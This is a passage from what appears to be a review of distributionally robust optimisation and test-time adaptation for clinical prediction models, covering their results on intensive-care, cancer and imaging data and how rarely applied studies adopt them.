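Other researchers have tried to make the ambiguity sets more realistic. Kalagarla's *Mixed-Feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* presents a Wasserstein set for records that mix numbers with categories, such as age with type of admission. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) addresses sets in which a small fraction of the data may change arbitrarily. If even 1% of cases can be anything and the loss has no upper limit, the worst-case loss can be infinite for every model, so it can't be used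 to choose between them. The paper's method uses the data to find a region that contains most of the probability, and builds the ambiguity set around it.

Better software may also allow a fairer test of these ideas. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library that applies some common ambiguity sets to XGBoost and LightGBM, so researchers can change the objective without changing the type of model. For trees and neural networks, however, the library solves the DRO problem only approximately.

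Worst-case analysis can be useful without robust training. A hospital can train its model as usual, then calculate the average loss on the 10% of patients for whom the model performs worst. If that loss is high, the hospital might collect more records from similar patients, or decide not to use the model for them. Namkoong gives an example from policy research, a study of how enrolment in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, affects visits to doctors. The finding did not hold in some subpopulations containing as much as 80% of the participants. Such a test reveals fragile results without making the model more cautious, but it covers only the changes that the analyst allows.

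### What has helped under concept shift

If concept shift comes from a missing variable, developers can try to find it. Liu and colleagues looked for the groups for whom the income relationship differed most between California and Puerto Rico. They trained one model on each place's data, reweighted both datasets to the shared distribution, and fitted a small decision tree to the differences between the two models' predictions. The largest differences were among college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education.

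Those jobs often depend on communication, and Puerto Rico is mainly Spanish-speaking, so the researchers added a census variable for English proficiency. The loss of accuracy fell from 10.3 points to 2.1, and accuracy in California stayed almost the same. The new variable improved all 22 algorithms in Puerto Rico. It made no significant difference when the algorithms were moved from California to South Dakota, where language was presumably not the problem.

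The same analysis can guide which labels to collect. Adding 250 labelled Puerto Rican records from the group with the largest differences improved accuracy more than adding 250 chosen at random. The researchers describe this case study as a heuristic illustration, and identifying the group already required labelled data from Puerto Rico.

Zeng and colleagues tried to supply missing context with a language model. They wrote each census record as sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]", and used the model to convert this text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained a small neural network on the embeddings of 20,000 source records. In a second version, they continued training that network on 32 labelled target records. This second version belongs with labelled updates because it uses target labels, although they call it test-time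 adaptation in their title.

They compared these networks with trees, five kinds of DRO and other methods that used the original table. The figures below show how often the embedding-based network came first, counting only the state pairs where the best method led by more than one point.

| Task | Without further training | With 32 labelled target records |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moving house | 78% | 86% |
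| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

The score was macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each outcome and averages the results. On the 500 state pairs with the strongest concept shift for public insurance, a neural network did worse with the embeddings alone than with the original table. Further training on the 32 records raised the score by 5.4 points, to 2.2 points above XGBoost. Over all 2,550 pairs for that task, the average gain was 1.2 points, so the labels helped most where the relationship had changed most.

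The comparison somewhat favours the updated networks, because they trained on 32 labelled target records in addition to the 32 that every method used to choose its settings. Zeng and colleagues partly checked the effect of this advantage by letting the embedding-based network use all 64 records to choose settings. Using half of them for further training instead was clearly better on the moving-house and public-insurance tasks, but only slightly better on the income task.

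The records used to choose settings were also half positive and half negative. A hospital where 12% of patients develop sepsis would need outcomes for about 133 patients to find 16 sepsis cases. A language model may contain information about how US states differ, but it is unlikely to contain any about one hospital's treatment habits. Even for the states, adding economic information from Wikipedia improved performance on some tasks and reduced it on others.

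A different approach is to pretrain a model on simulated drift. TabPFN is a neural network trained on a huge number of artificial datasets to make predictions from tables. It takes a whole training set as input and predicts new cases without further training. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) adds artificial datasets in which the causal relationships between variables change over time, and a second model generates those changes. The network can then use the drift in a hospital's past records to anticipate how the relationships will change next. According to the paper's abstract, no earlier tabular method had consistently beaten ordinary training under such shifts.

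Like DRO, this method prepares for shifts that its developers have imagined, but it learns to predict well on average over many simulated histories and gives no special weight to the worst one. It also needs the past records to contain some sign of the change. A gradual decline in risk may leave such a sign, but a protocol that starts after the last training record does not.

Pretrained tabular models may also reduce the number of labels needed for an update. *Toward Robust, Reliable, and Generalizable Models for Tabular Data* (2024), a thesis that includes the work on TableShift, introduces TabuLa, which can make predictions on tables it has never seen. Given a few labelled examples, TabuLa matched existing methods with as little as a sixteenth of the data. If the reduction is similar after a concept shift, a hospital could correct its model sooner.

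Some shifts add or remove columns in the data, as when a hospital starts recording a new blood test or stops ordering an old one. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) found in *TabFSBench* that such changes significantly reduce performance and have received little attention. The usual ambiguity sets contain only distributions over the same columns, so developers who expect a test to disappear have to prepare for that separately, for example by training a model that can work without it.

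## Do the methods help on patient records?

On patient records, robust training has usually done about as well as empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on the same data. Most of the exceptions come from studies that built a strong misleading clue into the data or trained on patients very unlike the target patients. Few studies have tested test-time adaptation directly. Two recent ones report small gains from methods designed for health records. In one of them, Tent, a method from image recognition, made the predictions worse.

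### Twelve years of intensive-care records

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, divided into four three-year periods from 2008 to 2019. Four hours after each admission, neural networks predicted whether the patient would die within a week, develop sepsis within a week, need invasive ventilation within a day, or stay for more than three further days.

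The researchers first measured how much a model's performance drops if it is never updated. The drop was largest for sepsis, where a model trained on 2008–2010 data had lost 0.090 in AUROC by 2017–2019. They then trained models on 2008–2016 data using ERM and several robust methods, and tested them on data from 2017–2019.

Group DRO treated each period as a group and minimised the loss in the period where it was highest. Invariant risk minimisation aimed to learn features for which the same classifier would be best in every period. Three distribution-matching methods aimed to give the features or predictions the same distribution in every period. Distribution matching does not require outcome labels, so the researchers also ran it with 100 to 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019. This is unsupervised domain adaptation and provides only indirect evidence about test-time adaptation.

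Some robust models performed significantly better than ERM and others significantly worse, but Guo and colleagues describe all the differences as relatively small. The largest difference in AUROC was 0.050, though it is unclear from the abstract whether this was a gain or a loss. Using more unlabelled patients made no meaningful difference.

Newer labelled data helped more. Adding the years 2011 to 2016 to the training data raised ERM's AUROC by up to 0.049. Models trained only on 2017–2019 did better still, by up to 0.071, with some exceptions for death and ventilation. For sepsis, these models were trained on about 5,000 patients, compared with about 12,000 for the 2008–2016 models, so the newer data more than made up for the smaller sample. But a hospital could not have trained such a model at the start of 2017, because it would have needed outcomes from the next three years.

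The next table shows what this means for 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if the hospital acts on any predicted risk above 10%.

| Training data | Method | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | ERM | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | ERM | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, plus 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019 | Distribution matching | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | ERM | 4 | 23 |

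The unlabelled patients made almost no difference, possibly because distribution matching can remove useful information when the outcome rate changes. Suppose sepsis affects 10% of patients in one period and 20% in the next, and some feature identifies septic patients perfectly. That feature is twice as common in the second period, so a method that matches the two distributions has to distort it, and the model then misclassifies some patients. In the Boston data, the share of long stays rose from 30% to 35% between the first and last periods, and the sepsis rate fell from 13% to 11%.

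Each robust method has a setting that controls how strongly it affects training. Tuning on the validation data also tended to select values so low that training was close to ERM. Raising these values did not improve performance.

### Training for the worst-off group of patients

The Boston study tested group DRO on a future period that was missing from its training data. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested DRO on an easier task, improving predictions for groups of patients who were in the training data. The groups were defined by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity.

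Their five tasks came from three databases. For 212,140 patients at Stanford, the models predicted death in hospital, a stay of at least a week, and readmission within 30 days. For 21,139 intensive-care patients in Boston and 30,680 across the United States, the models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. The researchers compared ERM on all patients against separate models for each group, equal sampling of the groups, choosing settings by worst-group performance, and five versions of DRO.

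With few exceptions, no method beat ERM trained on all patients, whether overall, in the worst-off group or in any other group. Most of the exceptions were in calibration. For deaths at Stanford, equal sampling reduced the average gap between predicted and observed risk for Black patients from 0.65 to about 0.30 percentage points. DRO reduced it from 0.68 to about 0.31 points for patients aged 75 to 89, and separate models helped the two youngest groups. These changes are small, but only 2% of the Black patients died, so an error of 0.65 points is large relative to their average risk. Some of the improvements may be due to chance, because there were so many combinations of group, method and measure.

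Choosing settings by the worst group's AUROC raised the overall AUROC for predicting deaths at Stanford by about 0.007 but worsened overall calibration. For predicting long stays, separate models and some versions of DRO improved overall calibration without lowering the loss. For predicting readmission, no method beat ERM.

When the groups were based on age, DRO worsened both ranking and calibration, particularly for younger patients. At Stanford, 0.7% of patients aged 18 to 29 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that gave every patient their age group's average risk would have a log loss of 0.041 in the youngest group and 0.170 in the oldest. DRO that compares raw losses will therefore tend to concentrate on the oldest patients, even if the model already predicts their deaths as well as the records allow. Of the five versions of DRO, the one that subtracts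 this baseline from each group's loss did the least harm.

The comparison may have somewhat favoured ERM. Pfohl and colleagues tuned the network's size, learning rate and dropout (a form of regularisation) for ERM, then reused those settings for DRO. In the earlier experiments on photographs, group DRO needed much stronger regularisation than usual before it helped. Pfohl and colleagues did tune DRO's own settings and its rule for stopping training early, which also limits overfitting.

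They conclude that developers who want better predictions for a particular group may need more records from that group, or new variables that make its outcomes easier to predict. These experiments tested models on patients from the same databases as the training data, so they show little about how DRO performs in a new hospital or time period.

### When robust methods gained

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared ERM with group DRO and six other domain generalisation methods at unfamiliar sites. To predict deaths in US intensive care, they trained models on hospitals in the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested them in the South. ERM had an AUROC of 0.879 and group DRO 0.856. A model trained on the South's own records had an AUROC of 0.852, so changing region caused no apparent loss that a robust method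 could recover.

For chest X-rays, training on data from elsewhere did lower performance. The models were trained on two US collections and tested on images from a hospital outside the US. Averaged over eight diagnostic labels, ERM scored 0.862, compared with 0.894 for a model trained on the target hospital's images, and none of the robust methods beat ERM. For pneumonia alone, ERM scored 0.718, group DRO 0.725, a distribution-matching method called CORAL 0.756, and the model trained on the target hospital's images 0.841. ERM's score had a standard deviation of 0.053 across five repetitions, so the evidence for CORAL's advantage over ERM is weak.

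The researchers then created harder shifts in the intensive-care data. In one experiment, they added an error-prone copy of the outcome as an input. The copy was wrong for an average of 10% of patients in the training regions but for 90% in the South, so a model that relied on it would do worse than chance there. ERM scored 0.305 and group DRO 0.317. The best robust method reached 0.400, far below ERM's score of 0.879 without the misleading input. When the copy was wrong for an average of 30% of training patients, ERM scored 0.694, group DRO 0.660 and the best method 0.726.

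Changing the data used to choose settings had a much larger effect than changing the training method. The results above come from settings chosen on the training regions. When the researchers instead chose them on hospitals with no recorded region, where the copy was wrong half the time and so gave no information, ERM rose from 0.305 to 0.678 and the best robust method reached 0.733. A developer can therefore gain a lot from validation data in which the misleading clue no longer works, even with ordinary training.

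In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues sampled patients so that men died more often than women in the training regions and less often in the South. With gender as an input, ERM scored 0.652, and no robust method was clearly better. Removing gender raised ERM's score to 0.766, but this simple fix requires developers to know which input is misleading.

Real shifts seldom reverse one strong predictor so neatly. *Evaluating Domain Generalization for Survival Analysis in Clinical Studies* (Pfisterer, Harbron and colleagues, 2022) compared ERM with four domain generalisation methods in five less artificial cases, using data on lymphoma and lung cancer patients. It did not test DRO or test-time adaptation. The models used only about five inputs, such as age and laboratory results, to predict how long patients would survive. The study measured performance with the C-index, the probability that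 a model correctly ranks which of two patients will die first.

| Source and target patients | ERM | Best robust method, chosen on target data | Robust method chosen on source data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphoma: clinical trials to routine care | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Lung cancer: one subtype to another | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Lung cancer: some treatments to others | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Lymphoma: younger to older patients | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
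| Lymphoma: lower to higher risk | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Robust methods outperformed ERM in two of the five cases when the researchers picked the best robust method using target outcomes. When they picked it using source data, as a developer would have to, most of the advantage disappeared in one of those two cases. This second comparison slightly favours ERM, because the ERM column shows the better of two models, chosen on target data.

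The robust methods' advantage over ERM grew as the source and target patients became less alike. In the lung cancer subtype case, the researchers removed clinical trials from the training data two at a time, which increased the measured concept shift. ERM's C-index fell from 0.63 to 0.56, while the best robust method's fell from 0.63 to 0.59. In a similar experiment on lymphoma, both started at 0.70, and the robust methods led by about 0.01 after larger shifts. Pfisterer and colleagues suggest that ERM may be enough when developers expect the target patients to resemble the training patients. They also note that a robust method may gain little from source groups that are too similar, as in the first lymphoma case, where the groups were random splits of a single dataset.

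Lu and Xu (2026), in *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, also found gains after a large shift. They trained readmission models on US diabetes patients from one racial group and tested them on patients from three others. Their method generates extra training records to compensate for underrepresented patients, and trains the network to rely on features that stay stable between the original and generated records. It raised the AUROC by about 0.020 on average compared with other methods and reduced two measures of unequal treatment by more than 25%. However, most developers have records from several racial groups and can train on all of them, as in the Stanford study.

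Reweighting old records has also helped after a known change in how hospitals recorded diagnoses. In October 2015, US healthcare providers switched to a new version of the diagnosis codes that was about five times as large. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) found that models trained on insurance claims up to 2013 got worse quickly in the last three months of 2015. They translated the old codes into new ones, then gave more weight to patients from before the switch whose codes resembled those recorded just after it. They also trained the network to represent patients from before and after the switch similarly.

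For heart failure, this raised the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) by between 0.002 and 0.018 for four types of network. The AUPRC summarises, across all thresholds, what share of the patients a model flags are true cases. Half the patients in this study had the outcome, so guessing would score 0.5, and the unmodified models scored between 0.57 and 0.71. The gains are small but consistent. The method suits this kind of shift, because a new coding system changes how a patient's record looks but not how ill the patient is.

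### Adapting intensive-care models during use

*Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (Lu and Nemati, 2025) is the most direct test of adaptation on patient records. Lu and Nemati trained a network on 24,943 intensive-care stays at one hospital (Site A) to predict a day in advance whether a patient would need a ventilator. They tested it on later patients at Site A, patients at a second hospital, and a sample from the Boston database.

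Their method, AdaTTT, is a form of test-time training in which the second task is to fill in missing parts of the patient's record. For each patient, the method:

1. Replaces some of the patient's values, choosing more often the variables that matter most for predicting ventilation.
2. Takes a gradient step that improves the network's reconstruction of the original values and moves the patient's features closer to four typical patterns learned from the source patients.
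3. Repeats this until it has taken five steps, then makes the prediction and restores the original network.

The researchers also adapted eight existing methods to health records, giving each the same network and tuning budget. The table shows AUROCs for some of them.

| Method | Site A, 2024 | Site B | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.840 | 0.838 | 0.753 |
| Tent | 0.822 | 0.831 | 0.743 |
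| T3A | 0.825 | 0.831 | 0.761 |
| SAR | 0.843 | 0.832 | 0.757 |
| CoTTA | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.766 |
| Standard test-time training | 0.826 | 0.828 | 0.765 |
| AdaTTT | 0.850 | 0.841 | 0.772 |

Tent did worse than no adaptation at all three sites. Most of the other methods helped in Boston, where the original model was weakest, but helped little or not at all at the other two. AdaTTT was best everywhere, raising AUROC over no adaptation by 0.010, 0.0035 and 0.019. Lu and Nemati report very small standard errors, but these reflect variation between repeated runs on the same patients. Only 104 of the test stays at Site A were positive cases, so each AUROC there has a margin of error of about 0.05 from sampling alone. Comparing methods on the same patients makes the difference between them less uncertain, but a gain of 0.010 could still be due to chance.

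AdaTTT also slightly improved the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, from 0.089 to 0.086 at Site A and from 0.111 to 0.106 in Boston. But if the score counts each stay once, predicting the average risk for every patient would score 0.053 at Site A and 0.104 in Boston, which is better than any of the models. In that case, the predicted risks were badly calibrated both before and after adaptation, and recalibrating them with a few hundred outcomes might have helped more than adaptation did.

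Restoring the network after each patient was important. When the researchers kept the changes from one patient to the next, performance at Site B and in Boston improved at first, then gradually declined as the updates accumulated. The same problem affects adaptation on long streams of images.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason for choosing the second task carefully. If Y is the main outcome and S is the answer to the second task, then under ideal conditions

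$$\text{error rate} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,H(Y \mid S)$$

where H(Y | S) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the outcome once S is known. This limit is not very demanding for a rare outcome. At Site B, 5.5% of patients needed a ventilator, so predicting that nobody would need one gives an error rate of 5.5%. The limit is lower than that only if the second task removes nearly two-thirds of the uncertainty about who will need one, which is a lot to expect from filling in laboratory values. Lu and Nemati also acknowledge that the method may be sensitive to extreme changes in P(Y|X).

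*TAMER* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports more consistent gains from adding two components to each of nine existing networks for health records. One is a small adaptation layer that learns to reproduce the network's summary of each patient and keeps updating during use. The other is a mixture of experts, a set of small networks that can specialise in different kinds of patient. Across four databases, the additions raised the AUPRC for death or readmission in 53 of 54 comparisons.

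Those comparisons split each database at random, so the test patients resembled the training patients and there was little deployment shift to adapt to. The extra components also made the networks larger. A breakdown for one network shows how much each component contributed to the AUPRC for predicting deaths. Guessing would give an AUPRC of about 10%. The two databases come from the same Boston hospital.

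| Version | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 53.0% | 50.7% |
| With adaptation layer | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| With mixture of experts | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| With both | 54.6% | 56.3% |

Adding adaptation to the mixture of experts gained 1.0 point on MIMIC-III and 0.4 on MIMIC-IV, each with a standard deviation of about two points. Elsewhere, the paper reports 52.7% on MIMIC-IV for a version with no updates during use, which it describes as equivalent to the mixture of experts alone. Against that figure, updating gained nearly four points, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from adaptation. The results also depended on the size of the updates, as a learning rate ten times higher reduced the MIMIC-IV score from 56.3% to 53.6%.

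Zhu and colleagues also trained on each Boston database and tested on the other. The AUPRC rose in 17 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 1.3 points from MIMIC-III to MIMIC-IV and 2.2 points in the other direction. Both databases come from the same hospital, although the paper presents this result as evidence that the method works between hospital systems. MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012 and MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2019, so some patients may be in both. The test also added both components at once, so it cannot show what adaptation contributed.

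### Why images may suit adaptation better

Several features of patient records make adaptation difficult. Batches of patients are often small. If 5.5% of patients will need a ventilator, about 40% of batches of 16 contain no such patient, so a method that expects both outcomes in every batch will often be wrong. Records also have gaps, which depend partly on which tests doctors order. *Fully Test-Time Adaptation for Tabular Data* (2025) adds that many methods rely on altered copies of images and on assumptions specific to images.

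Some of these problems do not arise with medical images. In Camelyon17, a benchmark for detecting tumours in microscope slides of tissue, accuracy fell from 93.2% at the training hospitals to 70.3% at new ones. Pfisterer and colleagues attribute the fall to differences in slide staining and in the hospitals' patients. Staining changes the colour of the whole slide but not whether it contains a tumour, so this part of the shift is close to covariate shift. A single slide also provides enough small image patches to estimate how its colours differ from those in training, whereas a single set of blood results is too little data to estimate a shift.

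Robust training has not solved the Camelyon17 problem. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which two domain generalisation methods were more than 10 percentage points less accurate than ERM on Camelyon17.

Adapting a model to new images still carries risks. In the four chest X-ray collections, the share of images labelled as pneumonia ranged from 1.3% to 7.4%, so a batch's statistics may change because the patients differ as well as the scanner. Some scanner changes may not require adaptation. In the London breast-screening study, raising a threshold reduced the excess recalls.

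Physiological signals share features with both images and patient records. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and different equipment can change the signal without any change in the patient. A seizure also changes the signal, and a method that corrected for it as if it were a change of equipment could remove evidence doctors need. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* introduces a benchmark for adaptation on EEG data, where privacy rules and a shortage of labels make adaptation attractive but its effectiveness is still largely unexplored.

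## How often applied prediction studies use either method

Most of the patient-record studies described so far set out to compare methods, so they are weak evidence of what developers choose when they simply want a working model. No one seems to have directly counted how many applied prediction studies use test-time adaptation (TTA) or distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The closest evidence comes from medicine, where reviewers have recorded how developers prepare for shift and whether they update their models. Both methods look rare in these reviews, although most of the reviews would have missed some uses.

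### Clinical studies that acted against shift

*Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) looked for clinical studies that had tried to protect a model against changes in the data over time. The search returned 4,457 references, and the reviewers read 75 papers in full. Only 15 studies qualified, including one from an author's own reference list, and 13 of the 15 used logistic regression. The next table shows what the studies did, and many did more than one thing.

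| Approach | Studies | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting | 12 | Re-estimating the whole model |
| Recalibration | 7 | Correcting the predicted probabilities |
| Incremental updating | 6 | Adjusting the existing parameters as new data arrive |
| Model selection | 6 | Using statistical tests to choose between possible updates |
| Combining models | 2 | Weighting the predictions of several models |
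| Changing the inputs | 2 | Recoding, grouping or compressing the variables |

Neither TTA nor DRO is among the review's categories, and none of the 15 studies appears to have used either.

The review's findings do not show that clinical researchers had considered the methods and rejected them. Its search ended on 21 January 2021, when Tent had appeared only the year before and most later adaptation methods did not exist yet. DRO was better established, but the review covered only changes over time, so it would have left out a study that used DRO to prepare for a new hospital or to protect a small group of patients.

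Fifteen studies are also too few to show that a method is rarely used. Even if they were a random sample and none of them used it, the true rate of use could still be as high as about 18%.

The 4,457 figure includes everything that matched the search terms, and 46 of the 61 papers rejected after a full reading were not about a clinical problem, so it would also be wrong to divide 15 by 4,457 and conclude that 0.3% of clinical studies dealt with shift. Guo and colleagues more usefully compare their 15 studies with the 130 publications covered by a general review of concept shift over time, and conclude that research on the problem had lagged in medicine. Guo and Pfohl added to that research a year later, when they tested group DRO on the Boston intensive-care records.

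### Methods for building models that generalise

DRO is a training method, so a review of training methods is more likely to find it. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) looked for methods that developers can use while building a clinical prediction model to help it work in new populations (*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*). They screened 1,761 articles from searches up to September 2023 and included 18.

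Two of the 18 concern DRO or closely related methods that minimise worst-case risk. Both require developers to know which variables are likely to change between populations. In a model of heart disease, for example, developers might expect the role of age and family history to be stable, but statin prescribing to vary with each hospital's policy. They then look for the model that performs best under the worst change in the unstable variables. Ploddi and colleagues say that one of the papers does not clearly explain how to find such a model, and they call for more research on how to build prediction models using the method in the other.

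Four other papers give more weight to source patients who resemble the target patients. This weighting can be done with unlabelled target data, so using such data during training was more common than DRO in this small collection.

Ploddi and colleagues write in their introduction that methods for improving generalisability are "rarely used in practice", but this is not a result of their count. Two out of 18 is also not a rate of use, because many of the 18 papers propose a method instead of reporting its use in an applied model.

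The database search could easily have missed work on DRO. Apart from one preselected paper and those found through citations, the review included only articles whose titles contained a form of "generalisable" or "transportable", or the phrase "dataset shift". The Stanford comparison that tested five versions of DRO has none of these terms in its title. The review also excluded any adjustment after development, which rules out TTA.

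### Plans for updating and actual updates

TTA is one way of maintaining a model after development, but few published clinical models include a maintenance plan. *A scoping review of AI/ML algorithm updating practices* (Otokiti, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined 390 clinical studies published between March 2020 and December 2021. Only 9% of the studies (about 35) mentioned a plan or method for updating the model. About 2% of the models (about eight) were in production, and the rest were still in research.

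The low use of TTA is therefore part of a wider neglect of models after development. A model that no hospital uses never receives deployment data, so its developers have nothing to adapt it to. The 9% figure may overstate how many models get updated, because developers who describe a plan may never carry it out. However, the studies come from the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic and may not be typical.

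Models already in clinical use provide a better test. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, searched for articles from January 2010 to January 2024 and found 37 that described a total of 56 models in use. Only seven of these models (13%), from four publications, had been updated after implementation. Developers had recalibrated four and removed inputs from two. The publication on the seventh did not describe the update, but the model was a random forest, which has no normalisation layers for a method like Tent to adjust.

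None of the 56 models shows any sign of TTA. If they were a random sample, the true rate could still be up to about 5%. However, only five of the models were neural networks, so most of the adaptation methods discussed earlier could not have run on the other 51. The review also excluded diagnostic models, and with them most medical imaging, where research on adaptation is more active.

DRO would have been harder to spot because Saelmans and colleagues recorded the type of model but not the objective used to train it. A logistic regression trained with DRO would have counted as an ordinary logistic regression.

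Their review also suggests that many developers never measured how well their models performed on new data. Only 15 of the 56 models (27%) had been tested on an outside dataset. Developers checked calibration during development for fewer than a third of the models, although poor calibration is the most common sign of change over time. In the earlier review by Guo and colleagues, all 11 studies that examined calibration found that it had deteriorated, compared with three of the 12 that examined discrimination.

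### What recent reviews recommend

Since 2025, reviews have begun to include TTA among the options for clinical models. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) lists it with retraining, fine-tuning, continual learning and recalibration as a possible correction for a medical AI system whose performance has declined. Its examples of TTA are research studies on classifying and outlining structures in images from different sites, and on answering biomedical questions with language models. It does not list DRO, a training method, as a correction.

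Guan and colleagues' review also shows that methods are hard to count by name. Under recalibration, it describes a technique that corrects for differences in how hospitals acquire images, in tasks such as detecting breast cancer. The technique aligns a model's predictions across image collections without using labels. It is a form of TTA because it changes the model's outputs using only unlabelled target data, but a search for that term might not find it.

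The number of studies using DRO also depends on whether the count includes ordinary penalised regressions, some of which are equivalent to Wasserstein DRO. Few developers of these regression models would have chosen the penalty to prepare for deployment shift.

Reviews of particular clinical areas mention adaptation more cautiously. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, from February 2026, recommends recalibrating a model when it moves to a new setting and presents domain adaptation as a more advanced option. *Artificial intelligence for ophthalmic vessel segmentation*, from October 2026, covers software that traces blood vessels in eye images. It lists TTA among the proposed ways to handle differences in cameras and patients, but warns that all of them carry risk. For adaptation done before use, it suggests comparing three models on a separate group of target patients: the unchanged model,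 one adapted by a procedure fixed in advance, and one trained with target labels.

Even basic monitoring is recommended much more often than it is practised, so a recommendation is not evidence that hospitals have adopted a method. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) covers 25 reviews, from a search that ran to the end of February 2026. The reviews consistently called for monitoring after deployment but contained few examples of established systems in routine care.

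*Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 sources, only nine of which described a monitoring method that anyone had tested or implemented in a clinic. Another review examined published frameworks for introducing AI into healthcare. Of these, 84% covered planning and 60% covered evaluation, but only 24% covered improving a system after deployment. A third review, on shift over time, included no study that had evaluated a model in active clinical use.

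These findings overlap to some extent. El Arab and colleagues draw on the 2021 review by Guo and colleagues, and they note that different reviews may cite the same studies and influential papers. El Arab and colleagues did not count TTA or DRO separately. But a hospital without working monitoring is unlikely to run a system that changes its own model, since that would need closer supervision than a fixed one.

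### Research use in intensive care and medical imaging

New applied studies still tend to compare methods other than TTA and DRO. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) used 216,536 intensive-care stays from three databases to compare five strategies: using a model without target data, fine-tuning or retraining it on target data, training only on target data, supervised domain adaptation, and training on source and target data together. They name neither TTA nor DRO.

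The study included a condition with no target data for training, which is the situation DRO is meant for. The other conditions ranged from fewer than 8,000 target stays to more than 32,000. Tranchellini and colleagues report that earlier sepsis research mostly deployed models directly or fine-tuned them. Fine-tuning consistently underperformed in their own tests, so a method's popularity in applied research is a poor guide to how well it works.

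Medical imaging offers more examples of both methods. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) used a version of group DRO to classify CT scans from four centres. The training data contained fewer than 1,300 scans, and the mix of diagnoses differed greatly between centres. The researchers chose to reweight the groups because this required no extra scans and no data from the target hospital.

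*Uncertainty-aware feature mapping and adaptive inference for brain tumor segmentation* used TTA in software that outlines brain tumours when one of the usual types of MRI scan is missing. The method adapts to a single patient's scans and, like Tent, changes only the scales and offsets in the network's normalisation layers. The researchers limited the changes to make the method more practical in a clinic.

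Even in imaging, TTA and DRO are not the usual choice. *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Musa, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) covers 50 studies from 2020 to 2025. The most widely used methods were domain adaptation and transfer learning, in which developers retrain an existing model for a new task or population. The review's other main categories include altering or standardising the images, adversarial learning, multi-task learning and continual learning, but not TTA or DRO.

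A study using either method could still fall within one of the broader categories. The review also focused on differences between patient populations, so it may have missed studies of adaptation to a new scanner. Fewer than half of the 50 studies had fully tested their models on data from another site or population, so the evidence for even the popular methods is limited.

### Fields outside medicine

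Research on test-time adaptation is common in computer vision and extends to several other fields. Xiao and Snoek's survey covered more than 400 papers. Niu and colleagues cite methods for classifying satellite and aerial images, recognising speech in noise, helping robots grasp objects, and locating objects in three dimensions from a single camera, a task that matters for driving.

These papers show that researchers are developing adaptation methods for remote sensing and driving, but not how often engineers use them in working systems. The medical reviews don't show this either, and they give no counts for machine-fault diagnosis or hazard forecasting. The rates could be quite different in these fields, since some, such as driving, provide far more data for a model to adapt to.

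Examples in the research literature can also make adaptation seem more established than it is. Sreeram and colleagues introduce the subject with phone photography and tumour segmentation, where models have to work in changing conditions. They give these as examples of machine learning in use, which does not mean that the models adapt themselves.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Neither Saelmans and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues identify a clinical system in routine use that relies on TTA or DRO. Documented maintenance of deployed models mostly uses labelled outcomes. For example, hospitals can fine-tune the second version of Epic's sepsis model on their own patients' data, and QRISK's developers update it every year.

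The London breast-screening study came closer to adaptation, because its researchers reset the threshold without waiting for outcomes. But they also relied on human readers' decisions, and the system was not yet affecting anyone's care.

Commercial systems could be using either method without documenting it publicly. The US Food and Drug Administration had listed 1,016 AI-enabled medical devices by March 2025, far more than the 56 models in the review of clinical implementation. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 100 commercial AI products for radiology, which found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of them. DRO would be particularly easy to overlook because it produces a fixed model that looks the same from the outside as one trained in the ordinary way, so a hospital would know that its vendor had used DRO only if the vendor disclosed it.

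## Why applied studies rarely adopt them

Six main factors could explain the low use of TTA and DRO: medical device rules, the kinds of model in clinical use, missing information, the way researchers plan studies, unfamiliarity, and doubt that the methods help. Each explanation would lead us to expect different methods to be rare. For example, a rule against models that change during use would discourage TTA but not DRO, which produces a fixed model. Updating models with labelled data is a useful comparison because developers seldom recalibrate or refit clinical models either.

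| Explanation | Discourages TTA? | Discourages DRO? | Discourages labelled updates? |
|---|---|---|---|
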